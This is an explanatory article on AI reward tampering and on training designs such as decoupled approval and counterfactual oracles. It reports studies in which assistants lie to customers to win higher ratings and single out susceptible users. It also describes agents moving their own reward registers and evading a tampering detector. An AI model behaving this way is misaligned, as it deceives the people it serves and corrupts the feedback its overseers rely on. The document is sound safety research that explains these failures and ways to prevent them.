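# Feedback an AI system cannot influence: decoupled, counterfactual and hindsight designs

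## How a trained system can influence its own evaluator

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems do. A person scores an answer or a conversation, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The evaluator is the person who gives the score, or the model that stands in for that person. This training works as long as better work gets a higher score. But a system that talks to people or acts in their surroundings can also raise its score by influencing the evaluator, and the algorithm reinforces that behaviour just as readily. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect or compute feedback so that an action cannot affect its own evaluation.

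### From scores to behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning is used to train the models behind ChatGPT. The developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, rate them, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Over many rounds, these small updates change the model's behaviour. Each update uses the response and its rating, but not the reason for the rating.

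People cannot rate every response in a long training run, so developers often train a second model to do it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing text. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any text a score for quality. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy at best. With enough optimization, the reward keeps rising after the real quality of the answers has begun to fall. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

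All of this assumes that the feedback follows what people want and will show when the system goes wrong. That assumption failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The model became sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began rolling it back within days. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both depended on whether users were pleased.

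A system can also earn a high score without touching the feedback, by behaving in ways its designers would reject. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing agent that circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The points counter worked as built, but the designers had counted the wrong thing. Getting high reward through behaviour the designer would reject is called reward hacking. Tampering is a narrower term for cases where the system changes the feedback process itself, so that the recorded feedback differs from what the evaluator would otherwise have given. A better points rule would fix the boat's behaviour, but it would do much less about an agent that can alter the counter.

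### An assistant that advises on purchases

Suppose a shop offers an assistant that helps customers choose a television. The assistant can read the full specification of every set in stock, but the customer sees less and has to ask. When the chat ends, the customer rates it from one to five, and those ratings train the assistant.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a setup very close to this, with one language model as the assistant and a larger one as the customer who decides and rates. They also measured the customer's true utility, which the ratings leave out. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the best deal available scored 1. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below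 zero. One assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when neither did.

The gap also appeared with human customers. In an online study with 200 participants, those who used an assistant trained on immediate ratings rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average straight after the chat. Buyers then learnt whether their item met the requirement, and the average fell to 2.65. Average utility was −0.16, and the regret rate, measured by whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 64 percent. The researchers gave participants the requirement, which makes the loss easy to measure. Real customers often have vaguer wants, so a bad purchase would be harder to recognise.

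### Four routes to a better rating

The crudest way for the assistant to get a five is to change the recorded score. If it has write access to the database that stores the ratings, it can do this whatever the customer thinks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can press a button to add to its own feedback score. The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards describes a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, replacing the program that computes its reward with one that always returns the maximum.

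The assistant can instead leave the database alone and change what the customer believes. The false claim about 8K resolution does this. It leaves the customer's standards unchanged, and a customer who knew the facts would give a low rating. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in a booking assistant trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. The booking tool always returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error, and over training the assistant learned to report that the booking had gone through.

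An assistant could also change the customer's preferences, which would leave no false statement for the customer to discover later. It could teach the customer to like whatever the shop has in stock, or lower their expectations until anything satisfies them. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating and gradually makes the user more inclined to give high ratings, or shifts the user towards wants that simple rules can describe.

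*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much a chat assistant can change what people choose. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers picked a book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles had been secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of participants chose one. With a chat assistant that listed sponsored books first but wasn't told to persuade, 26.8 percent did. When the assistant was instructed to persuade, the figure was 61.2 percent, and fewer than a quarter of those participants reported noticing any bias. Participants could then swap the book for a dollar, and the persuaded ones kept their books about as often as everyone else. Learning about the sponsorship lowered that rate by only about five percentage points. The experiment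 can't show whether the assistant changed people's tastes or their beliefs about the books. Because the models were instructed to persuade, it shows that they can influence choices this way, but not whether training on ratings would lead them to do so.

The last way a system can influence its evaluator is by changing the outcomes and evidence that the evaluator sees later. If the customer will rate the assistant after a month with the television, the assistant can gain by influencing what happens in that month, or by talking the customer out of buying the television at all. In the study by Liang and colleagues, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so those talked out of a good purchase had no new evidence that the advice was bad. The booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues sometimes discouraged users in a similar way after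 a booking failed, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another of their environments, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers simulated a good experience for those who went ahead, which could raise their later ratings in the same conversation, and the model learned to omit the drawbacks. They concede that it is unrealistic to assume every user would respond this way. However, in a separate environment modelled on therapy conversations, they made only 2 percent of users susceptible. The model still learned to identify those users from cues in their background and to behave properly with the rest, so its misbehaviour would barely affect an average over all users.

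A single message can influence the evaluator through several of these routes at once, and closing one route does little to close the others. For example, locking the ratings database does not prevent a system from making a false claim about whether a problem was resolved.

### Drawing the routes as a diagram

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to identify which variables a training set-up gives a system an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Some nodes are the agent's decisions, some are utilities, meaning the quantities it learns to increase, and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow represents direct causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In the paper's example, a recommender system picks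 posts for a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both posts and opinions affect clicks. The system can therefore get clicks by matching posts to the user or by changing the user's opinions so that their clicks are easier to predict.

The diagram for the television shop needs a few more nodes. The decision is the assistant's message, and the utility is the customer's rating at the end of the chat. Arrows run from the message to the customer's beliefs, from beliefs to the purchase, and from the purchase to how well the television serves the customer at home. The television's true specification has an arrow to how well it serves the customer, and another to the message because the assistant can read it. The customer's beliefs and preferences each have an arrow to the rating, and the message has an arrow to preferences because talk can shift them.

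An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by steering that variable. Everitt and colleagues make this exact by asking what would happen if one decision's influence reached the score through that variable alone. Write $U$ for the total score, $X$ for the variable and $d$ for some decision. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the score that would result if $X$ took the value it has under $d$ while everything else ran as under the agent's actual policy. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

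$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

They prove that, for a single decision, such an incentive can exist exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility.

In the shop, the paths from message to rating through the customer's beliefs and through their preferences both pass the test. The television's true specification fails because nothing the assistant writes can change the panel. The television's service at home also fails. The message affects it through the purchase, but no arrow leads from it to the rating, which the customer has already given. An assistant trained this way therefore has no incentive to influence how well the television serves the customer.

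As the 2019 paper on reward tampering points out, a diagram can rule out a control incentive but can't prove that one is present, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, not that it does. A diagram with a missing arrow can also wrongly rule out an incentive. If someone had forgotten the arrow from message to preferences, the diagram would have shown no incentive for the assistant to shift customers' tastes. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is or distinguish good influence from bad. Customers ask for advice because they want their beliefs to change, and the same arrow represents the effect of both accurate information and falsehoods.

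### Incentives, side effects and intentions

Removing a system's incentive to control a variable does not stop the system from influencing it. The definition of a control incentive excludes side effects, in which an optimal policy changes a variable that cannot affect the score. The disappointed buyers' televisions, for example, were irrelevant to the rating, and the buyers were harmed as a by-product of steering their beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, warn that an agent with no incentive to control some part of the world may still affect it systematically, so removing the incentive secures a good result only if that part is stable, meaning that undirected pushes are unlikely to harm it.

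An incentive is a property of the training set-up and does not determine what happens inside the trained model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention separately from control incentives, but shows that the two share graphical criteria, including that an agent cannot intend an outcome that its decision has no path to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use experiments to distinguish reward-seeking from repeating actions that led to high reward, which a model can do without representing reward at all. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores it, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

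To measure how a model's expectations about its grader affect its behaviour, researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents that described the grader's preferences in opposite ways. The models were saved versions from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it expected the grader to reward.

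Either kind of model would do damage as a shopping assistant. A model can learn to overstate a television's features out of habit, without any concept of a rating. A model that does have a concept of its grader may also try to seize the reward process directly, using a route that training never reinforced. Højmark and colleagues mention this as the limiting case.

### Why every design must assume a limit

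In general, even a clever learner cannot work out the true objective from corrupted scores. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues give every state of the world a true reward between 0 and 1 and add a corruption function, which turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. They judge a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that world. They prove that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer.

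The proof compares two possible worlds that produce the same records. Suppose the shop's records show that honest advice scores 0.2 per chat and flattery 0.9. In the first world, those numbers are accurate. In the second, the true values are 0.8 for honesty and 0.1 for flattery, and the corruption replaces each value with one minus itself before it reaches the database. Because the records are the same, the assistant behaves the same in both worlds. If it always flatters, it loses nothing in the first world and 0.7 per chat in the second. If it is always honest, it loses 0.7 in the first and nothing in the second. Any mixture of the two gives losses that add up to 0.7, so the loss in at least one world must be 0.35 or more. More data of the same kind cannot help, because it would also be identical in both worlds.

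Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states where an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward still has nearly the worst possible regret. The agent settles on the state that looks best and cannot check whether that state is corrupt. The general impossibility result also applies to agents that can learn about a state's reward from other sources, because they cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every source is corrupt in the same way.

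Every design has to assume some limit on influence. One assumption is that certain states, such as those in the developer's laboratory, are known to be clean and that only a few others are corrupt. For decoupled approval, Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering raises or lowers every score in a given state by the same amount. That fits a button that adds ten points to whatever score the customer enters, but it fits a persuasive message poorly because persuasion usually favours one answer over another.

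### When to take the feedback

How much a system can influence its evaluator depends largely on when the evaluator gives the judgment. A member of the shop's staff could score each draft message before the customer sees it, so the score is set before the message can tamper with the ratings. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval and consider it impractical, since a person has to be involved at every step. It also relies on foresight, the evaluator's prediction of what the message will lead to, and a well-written draft can mislead the staff member as easily as the customer.

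The feedback can also be independent of the action taken. In decoupled approval, the evaluator scores a different action from the one the system carries out, so an action that tampers with the evaluator is not credited with the inflated score it produces. The system can also act before the evaluator responds.

The shop can also use hindsight feedback, which means waiting to ask for the customer's rating until the television has been on the wall for a month. A false claim about 8K resolution then lowers the assistant's rating. In the diagram, the delay adds an arrow to the rating from how well the television serves the customer at home. This gives the assistant a control incentive over how well the television serves, which it can satisfy by recommending a good one. The assistant also has a control incentive over anything else the customer sees before rating.

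## Decoupled approval: scoring an action other than the one taken

Decoupled approval trains a system only on the scores of actions chosen separately from the ones it carries out. Uesato and colleagues published the method in 2020. It builds on an older proposal for agents that act on approval, and on the idea of learning about one situation while in another.

### From approval-directed agents to decoupled feedback

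Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. The usual design gives an agent a goal and lets it search for actions that achieve it. An approval-directed agent instead estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. A chess program built this way would play the moves that look good to its overseer. The overseer rates an action higher if they expect it to turn out better, so the agent needs no goal beyond the next rating. This limits the agent's ability, because it will pass over an excellent action if the overseer can't tell that it is excellent.

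In *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) draws on a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski to explain why this might protect against manipulation. An agent that tries to maximize a person's future evaluation can gain by brainwashing that person first. If the person instead evaluates the plan now, before being affected, they will generally give it a low score, because people don't want to be brainwashed.

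That protection needs a judgment that the action has not already affected. Ordinary training doesn't supply one, because the score arrives only after the action has had its effects. In their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a reward reading far above its true reward, no observation from another state will contradict the reading. They called such a state self-aggrandising. Their remedy was decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another.

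Suppose at most one of two states is corrupt. A decoupled agent gets the same reading in both states, that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This reading could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, so the agent can rely on it. An ordinary agent learns about each state only from inside it. It can't tell whether both readings are right, the first state is corrupt and really worth 1, or the second is corrupt and really worth 0. Everitt and colleagues proved a general version. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each state either from a state known to be clean or from more than $2q$ states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. Without some such limit, their impossibility result still applies.

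Uesato and colleagues kept the separation between what the agent does and what it gets feedback on, but dropped the cross-checking. Their evaluator scores an action in the agent's current state instead of a randomly chosen state, which keeps the feedback on situations the agent meets. The agent never has to work out which scores are corrupt, because the method relies on the corruption cancelling out on average.

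### How the update works

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Write it as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ is an action and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One round of the policy-gradient version goes like this:

1. The system observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy. Separately, it draws a query action $k$ from the same policy.
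3. It carries out $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$.
4. The evaluator scores $k$ as something the system could have done in $s$. The true approval is $\delta(s,k)$, but the system receives a recorded score $\tilde d$, which conditions in $s'$ may have corrupted.
5. Training adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the recorded score. It makes no update on $a$.

In symbols, with $\eta$ for the size of the step, the update is

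$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $k$ more likely. If $k$ were the action taken, this would be the standard policy-gradient algorithm, so a developer has to change very little to use decoupled approval. The optimization is myopic, meaning that training doesn't add later scores to the current one. Each score already takes the action's expected long-term consequences into account.

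Whether this works depends on the assumption that tampering shifts every score in a given state by the same amount:

$$c(s,k,d) = d + c_s.$$

Here $c$ is the corruption function, $d$ is the true score and $c_s$ is the offset in the state where the system receives its feedback, which in the steps above is $s'$. The action taken influences the offset, because it influences $s'$. But the system drew $k$ independently of $a$, so $k$ and the offset are independent too, and the average update splits in two:

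$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero. Written out, it is

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

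because the probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is the update the system would have received from uncorrupted approval. In ordinary training, the scored action is the action taken, so the offset depends on it and the split is not allowed. The offset then stays in the update and pushes the policy towards whichever actions produce the largest offsets.

The offset cancels only on average. A single update can still contain a large offset, so heavy tampering would make training noisier even where it doesn't introduce bias.

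### A worked example

The smallest test problem in the paper has two actions, labeled here as working (true approval 1) and tampering (true approval 0). Tampering adds 10 to the next score the system receives. The third column below gives the recorded score for each combination of action taken and action scored.

| Action taken | Action scored | Tampering adds 10 to every score | Tampering adds 10 only to scores for tampering |
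|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 1 | 1 |
| Working | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Working | 11 | 1 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the evaluator scores whatever the system did, so only the top and bottom rows occur. Working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training favours tampering. In decoupled training, all four rows occur. When the system has worked, a query about working scores 1 and a query about tampering scores 0. When it has tampered, the same queries score 11 and 10. Working scores 1 more than tampering in both cases, so the gap doesn't depend on how often the system tampers.

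Uesato and colleagues ran each policy-gradient method on this problem 100 times from random starting points. With decoupling, 95 percent of the runs favoured working on more than 80 percent of the steps, compared with none of the runs without it. The researchers attribute the failures with decoupling to starting points so unfavourable that the system explored too little to learn.

The fourth column is an illustration that does not come from the paper. Its one change is that tampering adds 10 only when the evaluator is scoring tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such an action self-aggrandizing, because taking it raises the score specifically for queries about that action. They acknowledge that self-aggrandizing actions break their assumption.

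Let $p$ be the probability that the system tampers. A query about working gets an average score of 1. A query about tampering gets 10 if the system has just tampered and 0 otherwise, for an average of $10p$. Decoupled training therefore reinforces tampering once $p$ exceeds 0.1. At $p = 0.05$, tampering averages 0.5 and becomes rarer, but at $p = 0.2$ it averages 2 and becomes more common, which raises its average further. Ordinary training has no such threshold, since tampering scores 10 every time the system tries it.

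So decoupling still helps here if the system starts out tampering rarely enough. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a similar guarantee holds when self-aggrandizing actions are sufficiently improbable at each step, but leave the proof to later work. In the illustration, the threshold depends on the size of the bonus. If tampering added 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

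The threshold also fits an interpretation from Farquhar and colleagues' 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. They treat decoupled approval as scoring an action against a baseline, which is another draw from the system's current policy. If the policy often tampers, the baseline will often involve tampering too.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, which estimates how well each action scores in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After a query, the estimate for $k$ moves part of the way towards the recorded score. In this version, drawing the query separately from the action is not enough, even when tampering adds the same amount to every score.

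The problem arises because the policy changes during training. At any moment, the action and the query are independent. But while the system's estimates favour tampering, it often tampers and often asks about tampering, so over the whole run, queries about tampering tend to fall at times when scores are inflated. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding, with the policy as the common cause of the action and the query.

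Suppose both estimates are 5 and the system currently takes and queries tampering 90 percent of the time. The average offset is 9. A query about working scores 10 on average and a query about tampering scores 9, but the system asks about working only a tenth of the time. With a step size of $\alpha$, the estimate for working rises by $0.1 \times \alpha \times (10-5) = 0.5\alpha$ per round on average, while the estimate for tampering rises by $0.9 \times \alpha \times (9-5) = 3.6\alpha$. The estimate for tampering rises faster because it is updated more often while the scores are inflated.

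When working has the highest estimate, the system starts to work. The offset then disappears, and frequent queries about working return 1. The estimate for working drops sharply, and the system goes back to tampering. Uesato and colleagues observed this cycle in their runs.

An importance-sampling correction fixes this by dividing each update by the probability of asking that query, so rarer queries get larger updates. In the example, working then gains $5\alpha$ per round and tampering gains $4\alpha$. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval, so the estimates eventually rank the actions correctly. In 100 runs of each method from random starting estimates, the corrected version favoured working on more than 80 percent of the steps in 98 percent of runs. The uncorrected version did so in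 15 percent, and ordinary Q-learning on approval in none.

### The Unlock Door experiment

To test the method with neural networks, the researchers needed an environment in which an agent could reach its own feedback. Most simulated environments deliver the reward through a separate channel that no action can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world without that channel. Feedback reaches the agent through registers, which are pairs of blocks in the same room as everything else. The distance between the two blocks encodes a score, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the score it receives. Moving one of the blocks corrupts the score only until the next score arrives, while moving the other shifts every later score as well. The blocks stand in for a person whose feedback, or preferences, a real assistant could influence.

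In the Unlock Door task, small apples worth 1 point each are scattered around a large room. A large apple worth 10 points is behind a door, which the agent opens by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if, at any point, the number in the register differed by more than 10 from the number the feedback system had written there.

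The researchers used a neural network as the approver instead of a person. They had already trained it on the same task with secure access to the true reward. It scored each queried action by how much better it estimated that action to be than the average available action. It took no account of tampering, so it did not penalise touching the blocks. This makes the test harder in one respect, since decoupling has to work without an evaluator that recognises tampering.

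| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
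| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The lowest rate is not zero because even an agent with no incentive to move the blocks sometimes disturbs them. The reference agent's rewards did not pass through the blocks, yet it disturbed them in 6 percent of episodes. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism intact. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched the reference rate, as one would expect if it had no incentive to tamper.

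Most of the improvement over standard training came without decoupling. The standard agent headed for the registers and ignored the apples. The approval agents trained without decoupling gathered apples as intended and interfered with a register only when their route took them next to one. They had no reason to set up a chance to tamper later, because each action earned only its own immediate score. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate from 18 to 6 percent for policy gradients and from 26 to 12 percent for Q-learning.

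These are averages over two training runs per method, each measured over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percent between runs, except under standard training, where they varied by 20 percent across three runs. The differences due to decoupling are much larger than this variation. The two policy-gradient agents' returns, 13.4 and 13.7, are too close to distinguish, because returns varied by up to about 1 point between runs. The comparison with standard training is also uneven, because the approval agents learned from a network that had already mastered the task and the standard agent did not.

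In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the researchers trained the approver to avoid tampering. Agents given standard training tampered in 68 percent of episodes, ordinary approval agents in 1 percent, and decoupled ones in 1 to 3 percent, so decoupling had almost no tampering left to remove. An evaluator who reliably spots tampering may make decoupling unnecessary, at least where the good routes don't pass the feedback mechanism.

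The penalty agent tested whether a developer could rely on detecting tampering automatically. The researchers trained a second network to estimate the probability of tampering, penalised the agent when that probability was high, and ended the episode when it passed one half. On a separate standard agent, the detector caught every episode that contained tampering. But an agent trained against the detector tampered in 84 percent of episodes, and in 46 percent it did so without triggering the early end. Uesato and colleagues conclude that detection works best alongside a method that removes the incentive to tamper, so that training at least does not reward the tampering that the detector misses. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished system.

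### What the evaluator has to know

The proof assumes accurate approval. In Unlock Door, a network that could already play supplied that approval over roughly 100 million steps. People could not feasibly provide approval for that many steps, although Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based agents that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

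Byrnes doubts that people can directly provide the approval for very capable systems. Such a system might consider plans billions or trillions of times, so developers would need a learned substitute for the human evaluator, and he asks what happens when the substitute's judgments differ from the person's. He also worries that if a system is inventing a new technology, its evaluator may not understand the terms in which it frames a plan, let alone know whether the plan is good. Decoupling solves neither problem, because it protects a judgment from the effects of the action taken whether or not the judgment is correct.

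Decoupling may even make judging harder, because the evaluator has to imagine what would have followed the query, whereas they can often see some of what followed the action taken. In the television shop, the customer would receive one message but rate another that the assistant never sent, including how the rest of the conversation would have gone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest easing it by choosing actions that people can judge more naturally, such as a robot's proposed destination rather than a command to one of its motors. They also mention proposals for using AI systems to assist the evaluator.

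When actions are larger, one high-level instruction can set off a long sequence of smaller steps, which may include tampering. Judging each action separately then gives less protection, because the system no longer has to set anything up in advance to tamper. Uesato and colleagues see this as a reason to add decoupling, but the evaluator also has to foresee more when actions are larger.

The approver in the experiments was also inaccurate in a subtler way, because it scored actions roughly as if the agent would play perfectly afterwards. A half-trained agent won't, so an action that works only with perfect follow-up may be a poor choice for it. Ideally, the scores would change as the agent improves, but Uesato and colleagues think people may find it unnatural to give feedback this way.

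### When influence favours one answer

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that corruption is equal across queries, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong for many real settings. They note that even REALab does not strictly satisfy it, though one of the main ways to tamper there comes close, because moving the base block of a register shifts every later score by the same distance. The good results in Unlock Door therefore provide little evidence about very different kinds of influence. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of both 2020 papers on the forum LessWrong, one reader welcomed the approach but was nervous about its reliance on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is."

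A conversation can influence ratings in both ways. Suppose the shop's assistant sends a customer one message and asks for a rating of another. If the first message was charming, the customer's generous mood may raise the rating of any draft by about the same amount, and decoupling removes the benefit. If the first message made the false claim about 8K resolution, the influence is self-aggrandizing, because the customer will now think better of drafts that recommend the misdescribed televisions and worse of an honest draft that says they fall short. Both messages come from the same policy, so a model that makes the claim in most conversations will also make it in most queries, far above any threshold like the 10 percent in the illustration.

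The query itself can also mislead the evaluator. In Unlock Door, the query was an action for the approver to score, and asking about it didn't change the approver. In a chat, the query is a draft message that someone has to read, and a persuasive falsehood in it can raise its rating whatever the assistant actually sent. Drawing the draft and the sent message independently doesn't prevent this.

Lasting changes in a user's preferences can also affect training despite decoupling. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) treats decoupling as an especially pure form of process-based feedback, which means feedback on individual actions instead of overall results. Such feedback removes the reward for changing what a user will want later, because the change does not affect the score for the action that caused it. But an action can still change the user's preferences,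 and the user goes on giving feedback afterwards. If a conversation leaves a customer caring only about screen size, later scores will reflect that preference, and the system will be trained on those scores.

### Beyond the training environment

The convergence proof for Q-learning covers systems that store a separate estimate for every state and action. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one situation changes behaviour in others. Uesato and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their corrected Q-learning agent still tampered twice as often as the reference agent. They also leave open whether a system trained with checks that prevented tampering could still tamper in new situations.

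Decoupled approval appears not to have been tested on a language model in any published work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on language models, which combines myopic optimization with far-sighted approval. The nearest later test of the 2017 remedy is Nik Khah's *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), which involves no training. It gave language models the history of a simple game in which two buttons pay out and a scorekeeper reports the results. Halfway through, either the payouts might have swapped or the scorekeeper might have started lying, and the reports alone were not enough to tell which. The prompt then added an independent record of what one round had paid, which was enough to settle whether the scorekeeper was honest.

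The larger models caught a lying scorekeeper almost every time. But Qwen2.5-72B called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed, although it answered perfectly when the prompt stated what had happened. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so current systems may well do better. The result is relevant to the older form of decoupling, where the agent must use extra evidence to work out which readings to trust. Decoupled approval avoids that inference but needs the much stricter assumption that corruption raises every score equally.

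## Counterfactual feedback: scoring by what would have happened without the system's influence

Decoupled approval cancels the effect of tampering only when the tampering raises every score by about the same amount. Counterfactual designs avoid that assumption by taking feedback from a situation in which the system had no influence. Developers can create that situation by hiding some of the system's answers, or they can have the system estimate what feedback people would have given if it had behaved differently.

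### The counterfactual oracle

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, but it still affects the world because people act on its answers. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that brings about its own truth. Such predictions are hard to fault because accuracy normally counts in a forecaster's favour. An oracle rewarded for accuracy gains by making self-fulfilling predictions whenever they are easier to get right than honest forecasts.

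Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle that has no such incentive. One round goes like this:

1. People ask about a measurable quantity $F$, such as a share price in three months, and the oracle produces an answer $o$.
2. With some small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs, which means that nobody will ever see the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
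4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting the expected value of $F$. An answer that nobody reads can't change the outcome, so $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ for every $o$. The best answer is $o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the outcome to expect if nobody reads it.

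Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing this month if nobody reads a forecast. Publishing a 10 percent forecast doesn't change that chance, but publishing a 100 percent forecast makes depositors empty their accounts, and the bank fails. The table gives each forecast's average squared error, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. Lower is better.

| Forecast of failure | Error if depositors read it | Error if nobody reads it |
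|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 |

An oracle scored on its published forecasts gets its best score by announcing that failure is certain, which causes the run. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on the last column, where a forecast of 10 percent scores best. This result holds whatever form the influence takes and however strong it is.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar procedure for systems that keep learning while in use. People label a random share of cases, chosen only after the system has acted on them. If the system can't predict which cases people will label, its behaviour on those cases is representative of its behaviour on the rest.

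### Forecasts that stop being true once people read them

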